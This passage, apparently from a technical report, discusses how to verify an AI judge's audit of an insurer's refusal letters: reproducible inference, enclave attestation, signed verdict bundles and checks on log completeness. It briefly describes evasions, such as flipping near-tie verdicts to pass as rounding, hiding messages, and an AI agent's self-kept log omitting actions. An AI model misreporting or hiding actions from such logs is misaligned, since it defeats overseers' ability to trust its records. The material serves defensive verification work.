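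Changing the batch size usually changed the numbers, but changing the content of the other texts in the batch never did. This helps privacy, because a second party rechecking one letter could fill the rest of the batch with dummy text of the same length. The second party should first test this on the model it is rechecking. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, warn that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, the choice of parts can depend on other texts in the batch. Cankaya tested several such models and did not see the effect.

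The exceptions were some models with weights quantised to integers. Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results in the AWQ format, and also in GPTQ, when vLLM used its Marlin kernel. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM switched to the ExLlama kernel and repeated runs diverged. ExLlama's source code contains atomic adds, which add partial sums in an order that depends on momentary conditions inside the chip. A fuller audit record wouldn't help, because nothing logs that order. The insurer would have to choose a different kernel before the audit.

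#### Recomputing without the same chip

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of a graphics chip. It reproduces how many products the chip adds at once (eight on the A100), how many bits it keeps, and where it cuts off the rest. Chips approximate some functions, such as exponentials, with built-in tables, so Cankaya recorded a real chip's answer for every possible 32-bit input. One of the resulting tables takes up 4 GB. The emulator also adds larger blocks in the same order as the software.

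In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the emulator exactly matched the output of the feed-forward part of a layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. It also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in the attention part at 4,000 tokens, and it matched a full pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100.

Some of these matches depended on knowing which kernels the software had used. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed maths library. Cankaya could find no pattern in how cuBLAS selects kernels, so the emulator needs a catalogue of the selections for each chip. When the emulator assumed the kernels of NVIDIA's open library instead, up to 71% of the values in one step differed on an L40, typically by one or two rounding steps. On the H100, a 100-token text triggered a closed kernel that the emulator couldn't reproduce, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed. This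 problem affects texts shorter than about 250 tokens. The insurer's letters may be that short, but the rule, definitions and worked examples in the prompt would usually bring the total above 250.

The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, a design that most of the leading models use, or chips from other manufacturers. It is also slow, so Cankaya proposes rechecking a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the second party rechecks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

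*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya calculates that rechecking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each would give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if it affected 0.1% of records. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, rechecking that many texts in a day would take about three high-end server processors for the raw arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the emulator's overhead.

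Sampling works less well when the important records are rare. If a dishonest run turned all 140 of the insurer's failures into passes, it would have changed 0.07% of the 200,000 verdicts. A random sample of 300 letters would catch this 19% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 4,300 letters. If 20,000 letters can be identified as refusals from the payments ledger, the second party can sample only those and have the same 95% chance with about 430.

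### Batch-invariant kernels

The insurer does not need to record the batch size if it uses batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab made matrix multiplication batch-invariant by using one kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, it split long sums into pieces of a fixed length, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

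Published figures for the slowdown vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels reduce throughput by about 20%. The lab itself gives that figure as the loss in matrix multiplication compared with cuBLAS. In its test of a whole server running an 8-billion-parameter model, writing 1,000 short texts normally took 26 seconds. With the lab's kernels it took 55 seconds, which fell to 42 after the team improved the attention kernel. LMSYS built on this work and reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang with its two faster attention options.

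*LLM-42* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In its tests, batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than cuBLAS. When one request that needed repeatable results joined ten that didn't, the whole server's throughput fell by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. According to *Detent* (2026), LLM-42's own method generates text the fast way, replays it with a fixed order of addition, and rolls back wherever the results differ. *Detent* itself uses existing batch-invariant kernels but prevents the batch from affecting which kernel is chosen, and it claims speeds close to normal.

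*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its own models, also describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal overall and negligible when the model is generating text. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels, one for when there is enough work to fill the chip and one for when there isn't, and made both add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek was assessing kernels written for its own models, so the report is weak evidence about the overhead the insurer would have with public software.

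The insurer could probably afford the slower public versions. Reading 60 million tokens of letters would cost about $72, before any enclave overhead, at the price Schnabl and colleagues reported for an ordinary graphics card. A run that took 62% longer, like Thinking Machines Lab's, would add about $45. The penalty to other users' requests criticised in LLM-42 doesn't arise on a machine that is only running the audit.

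The main difficulty is incomplete public support. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, though its developers have tested it on a long list of models. When several chips share a layer, vLLM fixes the order in which they combine results, except for data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. An A100 and an H100 can still produce different results, so the record still needs to include the chip and software versions.

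### EigenAI's reproduce-and-verify procedure

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service that packages these controls into a procedure an outside auditor can follow. A customer first signs a request that fixes the chip type, the driver version, the method for choosing tokens, the random seed and the digest of a container, which is a packaged copy of the program and its libraries. The operator runs the request and publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt containing a digest of each. The auditor then does the following:

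1. Download the encrypted record and the receipt.
2. Check the operator's signature.
3. Start the container with the exact digest and driver version.
4. Set the environment variables to match the recorded fingerprint, which combines the container digest, chip type and driver version.
5. Run the model on the recorded request with the same seed and the same method for choosing tokens.
6. Compute the digest of the new output and compare it with the one in the receipt. If they match, the result is verified. Otherwise, it is invalid.

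The model can't run on an encrypted request, so in a formal dispute EigenAI releases the decryption key only to enclaves running approved software. A committee of verifiers reruns the request in those enclaves and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds confirm the result, the operator loses money it had deposited.

The team tested the system with 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. All 10,000 runs matched, and changing the batch size by 20% or running other jobs in the background made no difference. Latency increased by about 1.8%. The team also found that faulty memory caused mismatches, so it now requires operators to turn on error-correcting memory.

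The developers made these measurements themselves, and 10,000 matches don't prove that a mismatch is impossible. If the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 60 of the insurer's 200,000 letters. A second party that finds one mismatched letter should therefore rerun the check on it before accusing anyone.

No runs matched between an A100 and an H100. The test's digest covered the models' token scores as well as their text, and the scores differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change a digest. The text and verdicts may have been much the same on both chips, but a digest can't show how similar two outputs are.

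The insurer would also have to replace the bare digests in the receipts with commitments, because an outsider could easily guess an output such as "pass".

### Statistical comparison

Sometimes the second party can't reproduce the original set-up, perhaps because a regulator has different chips. It can then check whether its results differ from the original ones by little enough for rounding to explain. Karvonen and colleagues developed two methods for doing this. The simpler one, Token-DiFR, needs only the original run's output text and, if the temperature was above zero, the random seed.

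The verifier gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the finished text. Because the whole text is already there, the model can process all the tokens together, often three to five times faster than it could write them. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen and computes a gap:

δ = (ℓᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (ℓ_c + *T*·*g*_c)

Here *v* is the verifier's choice, *c* is the token in the original text, ℓ is a token's score, *T* is the temperature, and *g* is random noise fixed by the shared seed. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. At temperature zero the noise disappears. In the BF16 example, if the original run produced "fail" and the verifier scores "pass" at 4.53125 and "fail" at 4.5, the gap is 0.03125. Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but a gap of 3 would be hard to explain by rounding.

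The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, it collects the same averages from honest runs on trusted machines. Karvonen and colleagues mostly evaluated their method at a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of honest batches.

The tests covered three models with up to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, compression of only the model's working memory. The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's internal numbers and detected 4-bit compression with only two tokens. The original run has to save those fingerprints, and they don't show whether the software chose the tokens properly.

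When the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 chips, the basic version of Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect when the largest model ran at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A different way of combining the gaps restored most of its accuracy. One honest program also differed from the others by as much as a real change in number format, so somebody has to decide before the audit which differences are acceptable.

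For the insurer, statistical comparison can show that the original run probably used the declared model and settings, but it can't settle the verdict on a particular letter. A dishonest operator could choose to change "fail" to "pass" only where the two were almost tied, so that each change would look like rounding. Cankaya makes a similar point about hidden messages, which statistical checks can limit but not rule out.

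The insurer and the auditor can reduce this freedom by agreeing in advance to count near-ties as unclear. If the judge answers without reasoning, they can set a minimum gap between the scores for "pass" and "fail". If it reasons first, the final gap is unreliable, so they would do better to run the judge several times and count any letter with mixed verdicts as unclear.

### Software updates

Some software updates break replay, which matters because the insurer may face a dispute years after the audit. When Cankaya compared CUDA 11.8 with CUDA 12.1, the model's internal numbers differed by 1% to 5% because the newer version selected different kernels. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. The release notes for that update listed no additions for the A100, but only a test can confirm that results stay the same.

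An update doesn't affect past runs, so the insurer should keep the old software to recompute their verdicts. EigenAI identifies each container by its digest, fixes the CUDA and driver versions, and forbids labels such as "latest", which can later point to a different container. The insurer should also keep a copy of the container and the weights for as long as anyone may contest the verdict, because lost software can't be restored from its digest. If the insurer updates the software between audits, it should treat the updated version as a new checker and publish a new digest.

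The old software may contain security flaws, so the second party should run it on a machine that isn't connected to anything else. Chips also wear out and go off the market. Cankaya's emulator could eventually make old chips unnecessary, but it doesn't yet cover enough models to rely on. A simpler precaution is to recompute the verdict within a few weeks, while the same chips and software are still in service, and have the second party sign its result. A court would then have two matching runs from the time of the audit, even if a third is no longer possible.

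### Repeatable mistakes

A verdict can be wrong even if every run reproduces it bit for bit. Consistency between runs doesn't make a judge reliable either. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was among the most consistent judges across identical runs but the most sensitive to rewording.

Making a judge deterministic can hide unstable verdicts. If a judge passes a letter in six runs out of ten, that letter is a close call. With every condition fixed, the same judge passes or fails the letter every time, so nobody sees how close it was. Before fixing the configuration, the auditor should run the judge on sample letters with several batch sizes and wordings, and examine those whose verdicts change.

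### What the audit record must contain

The record below combines Cankaya's list of conditions that affect the numbers, the fields in EigenAI's receipts, and the choices the insurer has to publish with the rule. The second party needs access to the full record. The public version can replace the letters, the judge's answers and any secret prompt with commitments.

| Item | What to record | Why recomputation needs it |
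|---|---|---|
| Rule and prompt | Exact text, definitions, worked examples and their order | A change in wording can change verdicts |
| Letters | Commitment to the full set, the order of processing, and the program that turns each letter into model input | The second run must read the same input |
| Other facts | Ledger entries and any other data the checker uses, with their dates | A later ledger may classify a claim differently |
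| Ordinary code | Digest of the checker, including the part that reads the judge's answers | An answer the code can't read may count as a failure |
| Model | Digest of the exact weights in their quantised form, and of the tokeniser that splits text into tokens | Quantisation changes the numbers more than most other factors |
| Chips | Exact model of chip, and whether error-correcting memory was on | Chips from the same generation can differ |
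| Division of work | Number of chips and how they shared the model, for reading and for writing | Sharing a layer can change the order of addition |
| Software | Container digest, with the versions of the driver, CUDA, PyTorch, the program running the model and the attention code | An update may select different kernels |
| Kernels and settings | Quantisation kernel, any custom kernels, environment variables and batch-invariant mode | Some kernels use atomic adds and can't repeat their results |
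| Batches | Batch size at every step, unless the kernels are batch-invariant; if reading and writing share a batch, also the stage and length of each text | Batch size can change the order of addition |
| Choice of tokens | Temperature, limits on which tokens are eligible, random seed, rule for ties and maximum length | The same scores can lead to different text |
| Repeated judgements | Number of runs per letter and the rule for combining them | One run and a majority of five can disagree |
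| Results | Verdict and full answer for each letter, the totals, and a fingerprint of the model's final internal numbers | The second party needs something to compare at each standard |
| Standard of comparison | Same verdict, same text or same bits; for a statistical test, the threshold and the honest runs used to set it | Otherwise the parties can argue afterwards about what counts as a match |
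| Signature | Who ran the checker and when, with a signature covering every item above | Nobody can later substitute a different configuration |

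## Sealing the checker and signing its verdict

An audit record can name the right checker, model and chip and still be false. The insurer could run a more lenient judge model, enter the agreed model's digest in the record and sign it. With attestation, the processor computes the digest from the software it loads and signs it with a key that the insurer cannot access.

### Attestation step by step

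The procedure depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these secrets, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Anyone can then confirm that a signature comes from a genuine chip, unless somebody has extracted the secrets or the manufacturer has mishandled its own keys.

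In the insurer's audit, attestation would work as follows.

1. Measure. When the insurer starts the enclave, the chip computes a digest of the first layer of software before running it. Each layer then does the same for the next, from the firmware through the operating system to the checker.
2. Create a key. The enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. Challenge. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
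4. Sign. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key.
5. Compare. The auditor checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement equals the reference value, which is the measurement the agreed software should produce.
6. Release. The insurer makes the same checks with its own nonce. Only if everything matches does it encrypt the letters to the enclave's public key and send them.

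A common way to combine the layers into one measurement is a hash chain:

*M*ₙ = *H*(*M*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ))

Here *L*ₙ is layer *n* of the software and *M*ₙ is the measurement after loading it. Changing any layer changes every later measurement, so a single number covers the whole stack.

The nonce prevents the insurer from presenting an old report, perhaps from when the enclave held different software. The signed report must include the public key because otherwise someone could show the insurer a genuine report from one machine and collect the letters on another.

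It also matters that the client verifies the enclave before sending it any text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, studied services that relay requests to language models. They criticise existing versions that use enclaves because the client verifies the enclave only after sending its text, when a bad enclave would already have it. Their own client software holds the text back until the check succeeds.

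A judge model usually runs on a graphics card, which needs its own attestation. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The processor's enclave sends the card a nonce, and the card signs its measurements with a key it creates at start-up. The verifier asks NVIDIA's servers whether the card's certificates are still valid and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The card and the processor also agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

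Attesting the processor and the card together took about 1.2 seconds on Schambach and colleagues' machine, a negligible delay in a monthly audit. The figure excludes network delays, and the test skipped some checks. The processor was a pre-production model that Intel's verification library couldn't verify, and the team's software didn't recognise all of the card's measurements.

#### Changes after start-up

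A measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover what happens later. Trask and colleagues point out that if an enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed its report. Schambach and colleagues found a similar weakness in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers. Its administrators can normally open a command line inside a running enclave and read the data.

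EnclaveX therefore measures the application separately and releases decryption keys only to that application. This extra attestation took 0.015 seconds on average. EnclaveX also disables the operating system's ability to dump memory to a file. Trask and colleagues recommend removing remote login, keyboard and screen support from the enclave's operating system. A matching measurement shows only that the enclave is running the agreed software, so the auditor has to confirm from the source code that this software includes such restrictions.

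The judge model's weights are often too large to include in the start-up image. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the measured code receives the weights after the enclave starts, computes their digest and adds it to the signed statement. The digest's reliability therefore depends on that code.

### From a measurement to known code

A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded particular software, but not what that software does. If the insurer bought its checker from a company that kept the code secret, the enclave's measurement could match the company's reference value, and the program might still pass every letter from one regional office. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that when the code is secret, the verifier learns only that something with a given digest is running and has to trust the supplier for everything else.

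For public code, the solution is a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into a byte-for-byte identical program every time. Ordinary builds often differ because they include details such as the time of compilation. With a reproducible build, the auditor can download the source, build the program and calculate the measurement that the enclave should report. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

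Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, which include the processor's microcode and security firmware. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already trust the same manufacturer to sign the attestation. These layers are also identical for every customer, so the insurer couldn't install a special version for its own audit. The signed report includes their version numbers, so the auditor can reject outdated versions.

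Someone still has to read the source code and decide whether it is safe. Xie and colleagues made this easier by keeping the trusted part of their relay to 851 lines. They planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. The results are encouraging, but the faults were planted and the program was small. A checker with a judge model also depends on graphics drivers and the program that runs the model, which together are far larger than the relay's trusted code.

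#### Checking code that must stay secret

Imamura proposes a way to check private code without publishing it. One enclave builds the program and another runs automated tests on its source code. Both enclaves use public software, so the verifier can work out their measurements independently. They issue these certificates:

- Build certificate: (*h*ₛ, *h*_c, *m*_b), where *h*ₛ is the digest of the source code, *h*_c the digest of the build settings and *m*_b the measurement of the finished program.
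- Code-audit certificate: (*h*ₛ, *h*_c, *A*, *R*), where *A* describes the tests and *R* gives their results. The certificate also includes the digest of any private material that the tests used.

When the finished program runs in its own enclave, the chip reports a measurement *m*. The verifier accepts the program if *m* = *m*_b and both certificates contain the same *h*ₛ and *h*_c. This shows that the running program came from source code that gave results *R*, without revealing the source or the program to the verifier.

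Imamura designed a complete chain but built only the step that issues code-audit certificates. The prototype runs in Intel SGX enclaves. It checks a Python script's syntax, scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security flaws, and signs the results together with the script's digest. Imamura gives no timings.

For the insurer, a clean Bandit report would be weak evidence, because a program can have no security flaws and still apply the refusal rule too leniently. A better test would run the secret checker on sample letters whose correct verdicts the parties had already agreed on. Imamura's design would allow this because it accepts any automated test. The regulator should choose the test, since a supplier could otherwise run many tests and show only the favourable results.

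Trask and colleagues suggest another method for code that is only partly secret. Each party shows the other its code with the sensitive sections blacked out, and the enclave confirms that those sections call only functions from an approved list. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't leak the letters. This protects the customers but doesn't show that the hidden code checks their letters correctly.

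### The signed bundle for one reply

The enclave also has to tie its verdict to a particular input. Bicakci's design for scoring grant proposals does this with a signed bundle for each document. The bundle contains a digest of the original file, which identifies it in the archive, and a digest of the canonical input, which identifies the text that the model read. The canonical input is a plain-text version in a standard form, with metadata, hidden text and invisible characters removed.

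In symbols, the contents and the signed bundle are:

*E* = {*H*_orig, *H*_can, *H*_I, *H*_O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*}

*B* = *E* ‖ Sign(*E*)

The sign ‖ means that the signature is attached to the contents. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrote: "We are unable to pay for your physiotherapy because your policy covers six sessions a year. Please call us with any questions." If the insurer and the auditor have agreed that a general telephone number is not a route of appeal, the bundle might look like this, with invented digests:

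| Field | What it contains for this reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *H*_orig | Digest of the stored PDF, including its metadata | 91c4… |
| *H*_can | Digest of the letter's plain text | 2be7… |
| *H*_I | Digest of everything the judge model read: instructions, rule and letter | d05a… |
| *M* | Measurement of the checker, judge model, rule and prompt | 7f13… |
| *A* | The chip's signed attestation report, with its nonce | Signed report |
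| *O* | The checker's answer | Refusal: yes. Reason: yes. Appeal route: no. Verdict: fail. |
| *H*_O | Digest of that answer | a86e… |
| *τ* | Time from an independent timestamping service | 2 April, 03:14 UTC |
| Sign(*E*) | Signature from a key created inside the enclave for this session | Signature |

If the insurer changed "fail" to "pass", the answer would no longer match *H*_O or the signature. If it edited the archived letter, the file would no longer match *H*_orig. A different prompt would change *M*, which the auditor compares with the published list of approved digests.

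The insurer would have to adapt the design. Bicakci converts documents to plain text outside the enclave and relies on an auditor to confirm that the conversion followed the policy. The insurer's auditor can't check this without reading the letters, so the conversion should take place inside the enclave. The insurer should also replace the bare digests of the letter with commitments. The bundle doesn't list batch sizes or a random seed, so anyone who wants to recompute the verdict would also need the fuller audit record.

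The insurer could keep the 200,000 bundles and publish only a signed monthly verdict with a commitment to the whole set. If a letter were disputed, the insurer could then produce that letter's bundle without revealing any others.

A regulator may check these signatures months later. Imamura explains that a certificate for finished work doesn't need a fresh nonce, because it concerns a past computation and not the present state of a machine. But if the manufacturer discovers a security flaw and revokes the firmware version that the enclave used, the certificate fails verification, and somebody has to repeat the work on an updated machine. This gives the insurer another reason to keep the letters, the software and the weights.

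Bicakci did not benchmark the design and advises agencies to measure its overhead on their own systems.

### Rerunning the check in a second enclave

Attestation identifies the code that the enclave loaded, and the enclave's signature connects the verdict to that code. Neither would reveal hardware calculation errors, such as the memory faults that EigenAI's developers found in testing. Someone who stole a chip's signing key, as researchers have done with current chips, could sign any verdict.

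Running the check again in a second enclave, preferably from another manufacturer, addresses both problems. The second enclave goes through its own attestation before the insurer encrypts the letters to its key. It confirms that the letters match the published commitment and judges them with the same checker. The first enclave then verifies the second and sends it an encrypted list of the original verdicts. The second enclave compares the lists letter by letter and signs the number of differences. The auditor sees the two totals and the number of differences, but none of the letters.

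*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes enclaves and blockchains as different ways to show that a computation was done correctly. A blockchain relies on several computers agreeing on the result, but it doesn't normally keep the data secret. Sealed recomputation also uses agreement between machines, while keeping the letters hidden.

The second run makes a false verdict harder to produce but gives an attacker another place to steal the letters. Schnabl and colleagues make this point about running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. Suppose the chance that an attacker can break a given enclave is *p*, and that breaking one doesn't make the other easier to break. Then:

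- Chance of forging both verdicts: *p*²
- Chance of stealing the letters from at least one enclave: 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

If *p* were 1%, the chance of a successful forgery would fall from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance of a leak would rise to almost 2%.

The insurer can reduce the added privacy risk by rerunning only a random sample, such as the 430 refusals suggested for ordinary recomputation. The auditor should choose the sample after the first enclave has signed its results, so that nobody can take extra care with the letters that will be checked.

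Finding an independent second manufacturer is difficult. The pilots described below combined NVIDIA graphics cards with processors from either AMD or Intel. Running the check on one machine with each processor would protect against a stolen AMD or Intel key, and if both machines used the same model of card, their results could match bit for bit. But both machines would still depend on NVIDIA. Using another company's card in one of them would remove that dependence, but its rounding would differ, so the auditor could compare only the verdicts and would have to expect a few mismatches on borderline cases. Even with matching cards, the auditor would first need to test whether switching on confidential mode changes the numbers, because the replay experiments described earlier did not establish this.

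Sealed recomputation also requires the checker to be deterministic. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three processor set-ups, only one of which used an enclave. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the same general-knowledge questions, and the team attributes the differences to random token sampling. An enclave could have validly signed any of these scores, but a second enclave would probably not have reproduced it.

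Two enclaves running the same software will still share its bugs and misread the same letters. Schnabl and colleagues left audits using enclaves from several manufacturers for future work, and the pilots below did not report a second sealed run.

### The overhead of an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues' measurements separate the cost of the enclave from the cost of doing without a graphics card:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
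|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics card, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower on the same number of cores, but it more than doubled the cost because Amazon's system reserved some cores for the host and so required a larger machine. According to the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics card. The paper instead gives the figure as 21.7 times, which is the ratio for ordinary processor cores without an enclave.

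Graphics cards with a confidential mode can now avoid most of that penalty, but estimates of the remaining overhead vary widely. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than their own measurements.

Schambach and colleagues measured a much higher overhead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model that Schnabl and colleagues used, on an H200 card with an Intel processor. With short texts of 128 tokens, the confidential mode increased the time between tokens by up to 73.9%. The overhead tended to fall as the batch size rose from 1 to 64 requests, and the lowest figure was 35.2%.

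*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports results from a much larger model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 cards using enclaves from Tinfoil. Tinfoil published the article, so it has an interest in the results. In normal operation, the confidential mode added 6.7%. The hardware has improved quickly, since Schnabl and colleagues had written a year earlier that the technology did not support several cards at once.

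| Test | Overhead of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues: time between tokens, small model | 35.2% to 73.9% |
| Schambach and colleagues: time to first token, small model | 11.2% to 38.3% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma: GLM-5.1, normal operation | 6.7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma: GLM-5.1, with tools for inspecting its internal numbers | 33.4% |

These results are compatible because the card runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode, and the delay comes from encrypting and copying data between the card and the processor. A small model processing one short text finishes each step quickly, so the delay makes up a large share of the total time. With a large model, a long text or a full batch, the card computes for longer between transfers. Schambach and colleagues found that the overhead on time to first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as the input grew from 32 to 1,024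 tokens.

Software can also multiply the number of transfers. To generate a token, the processor normally has to send the card hundreds of instructions. CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the sequence once, lets the processor start the whole recording with one instruction. Pour Demain wanted to inspect the model's internal numbers with a tool called vllm-lens, which works only with CUDA Graphs turned off.

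McCann-Sayles and Verma give detailed timings for a second, unnamed model. The confidential mode added 0.049 seconds with CUDA Graphs and 0.525 seconds without them, more than ten times as much. Their headline overhead of 33% to 38% comes from comparing sealed and unsealed runs that both used the inspection tool. The sealed run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as the 0.445 seconds for an ordinary, unsealed run. Most of that increase came from turning off CUDA Graphs, which slowed the model even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning them off only for the layers under inspection, but nobody in the trial had tried this.

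The insurer's audit record should include a fingerprint of the judge model's final internal numbers. Collecting it the way vllm-lens does could slow the audit more than the enclave does, so the checker's developers would do better to compute it as part of the normal recorded sequence.

Without such a tool, the insurer could afford the enclave. Reading one month's letters with Thinking Machines Lab's slower but repeatable kernels would cost about $117. The enclave would raise that by between 6.7% and 35.2%, to between $125 and $158. A complete second run would double the total to between $250 and $316. This estimate is rough because it combines tests of different systems and leaves out the tokens in the judge's instructions and any higher rental price for confidential machines.

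### Pilots between organisations

The first trial between two organisations took much longer to agree on than to run. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI developer Anthropic that tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 card. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that lets each side review and approve the code before it accesses private data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* dates the pilot to 2024 and confirms that it used only public assets.

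The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was spent preparing and approving the computation. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but they had no real secrets at stake, and five rows of data are too few to draw conclusions about performance.

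In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are private. AVERI, an institute for independent AI evaluation, tested it with unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts about harmful content in a local context. The enclave ran on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and an H100 card.

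Isaac and colleagues write that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, describes some gaps in the evidence for this. Gemini needed proprietary code that the project could not replace with public libraries, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code and reference values for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because that requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

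AVERI therefore had to trust Google not to have a way around the seal, even though hiding the prompts from Google was one of the main aims. This was still better than sending the prompts through Google's ordinary service, which would have received them in readable form. In the insurer's audit, the company that runs the enclave should therefore not also write uninspected code for it and verify its attestation.

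In the Gemini pilot, the model answered the prompts inside the enclave, but AVERI's staff read and judged the answers themselves. This suited AVERI, which owned the questions and was allowed to see the responses. The insurer's auditor isn't allowed to read the letters, so the judging has to happen inside the enclave too.

Trask, Messing and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not hardware speed. For a monthly audit, much of that work could be done once. The parties would need to reapprove the checker only when its code, model or rule changed, though each month would require a new commitment to the letters.

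*Cove* (2026) tries to make such arrangements reusable. Earlier projects designed a new protocol, with its own chain of trust, for each kind of audit. Cove provides standard attested steps that developers can combine, using the signed output of one step as the input to the next. The paper describes how to use these steps for confidential benchmarks, for checks between two parties on each other's models, and for proving that an answer came from a model with a stated test result. Cove's designers have published the code and run a complete confidential benchmark on Intel enclaves. A monthly check of stored letters would need similar steps, but the Cove demonstration tested a model rather than an archive of its past replies.

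## Showing that the audited records are real and complete

The signed bundle ties a verdict to particular letters, but the insurer chooses which letters to send to the enclave. Its staff could write 20,000 refusal letters that follow the rules and send those instead. The checker would pass them, the enclave would sign the verdict, and a second enclave would reproduce it, but the regulator would learn nothing about the letters customers received.

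The auditor therefore also has to establish that the records are authentic and complete. A record is authentic if it is a reply the insurer sent to a customer, word for word. The records are complete if the insurer withheld no reply that belongs in the audit. Auditors of company accounts already test authenticity and completeness separately, as Zhao explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). The international auditing standard ISA 315 calls authenticity "occurrence".

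Suppose 140 of the insurer's 200,000 replies break the rule. If the insurer leaves out those 140, the remaining records are authentic but incomplete. If it adds 200,000 invented replies that comply, the records are complete but not all authentic, and the failure rate falls from 0.07% to 0.035%. If it replaces those 140 with corrected versions, the records are incomplete and some are not authentic.

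### Why the insurer's own log is not enough

Signing a log does not reveal what its owner left out. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the insurer's case, the first might be that it sent three proper letters and logged all three. In the second, it sent the same three and a fourth that broke the rule, but didn't log the fourth. The two logs and their signatures are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. Because the claim that every letter complied is true only in the first history, the only safe answer is that the claim can't be decided from the log alone.

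One genuine letter that breaks the rule disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs a record that the insurer does not write and that would include any letter that breaks the rule.

Zhao imagines a firm whose AI agent emails documents. The agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, and every signature is valid. The firm's mail gateway recorded four emails of this kind from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the fourth email undecided until another record identifies the sender.

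Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai, Yang and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

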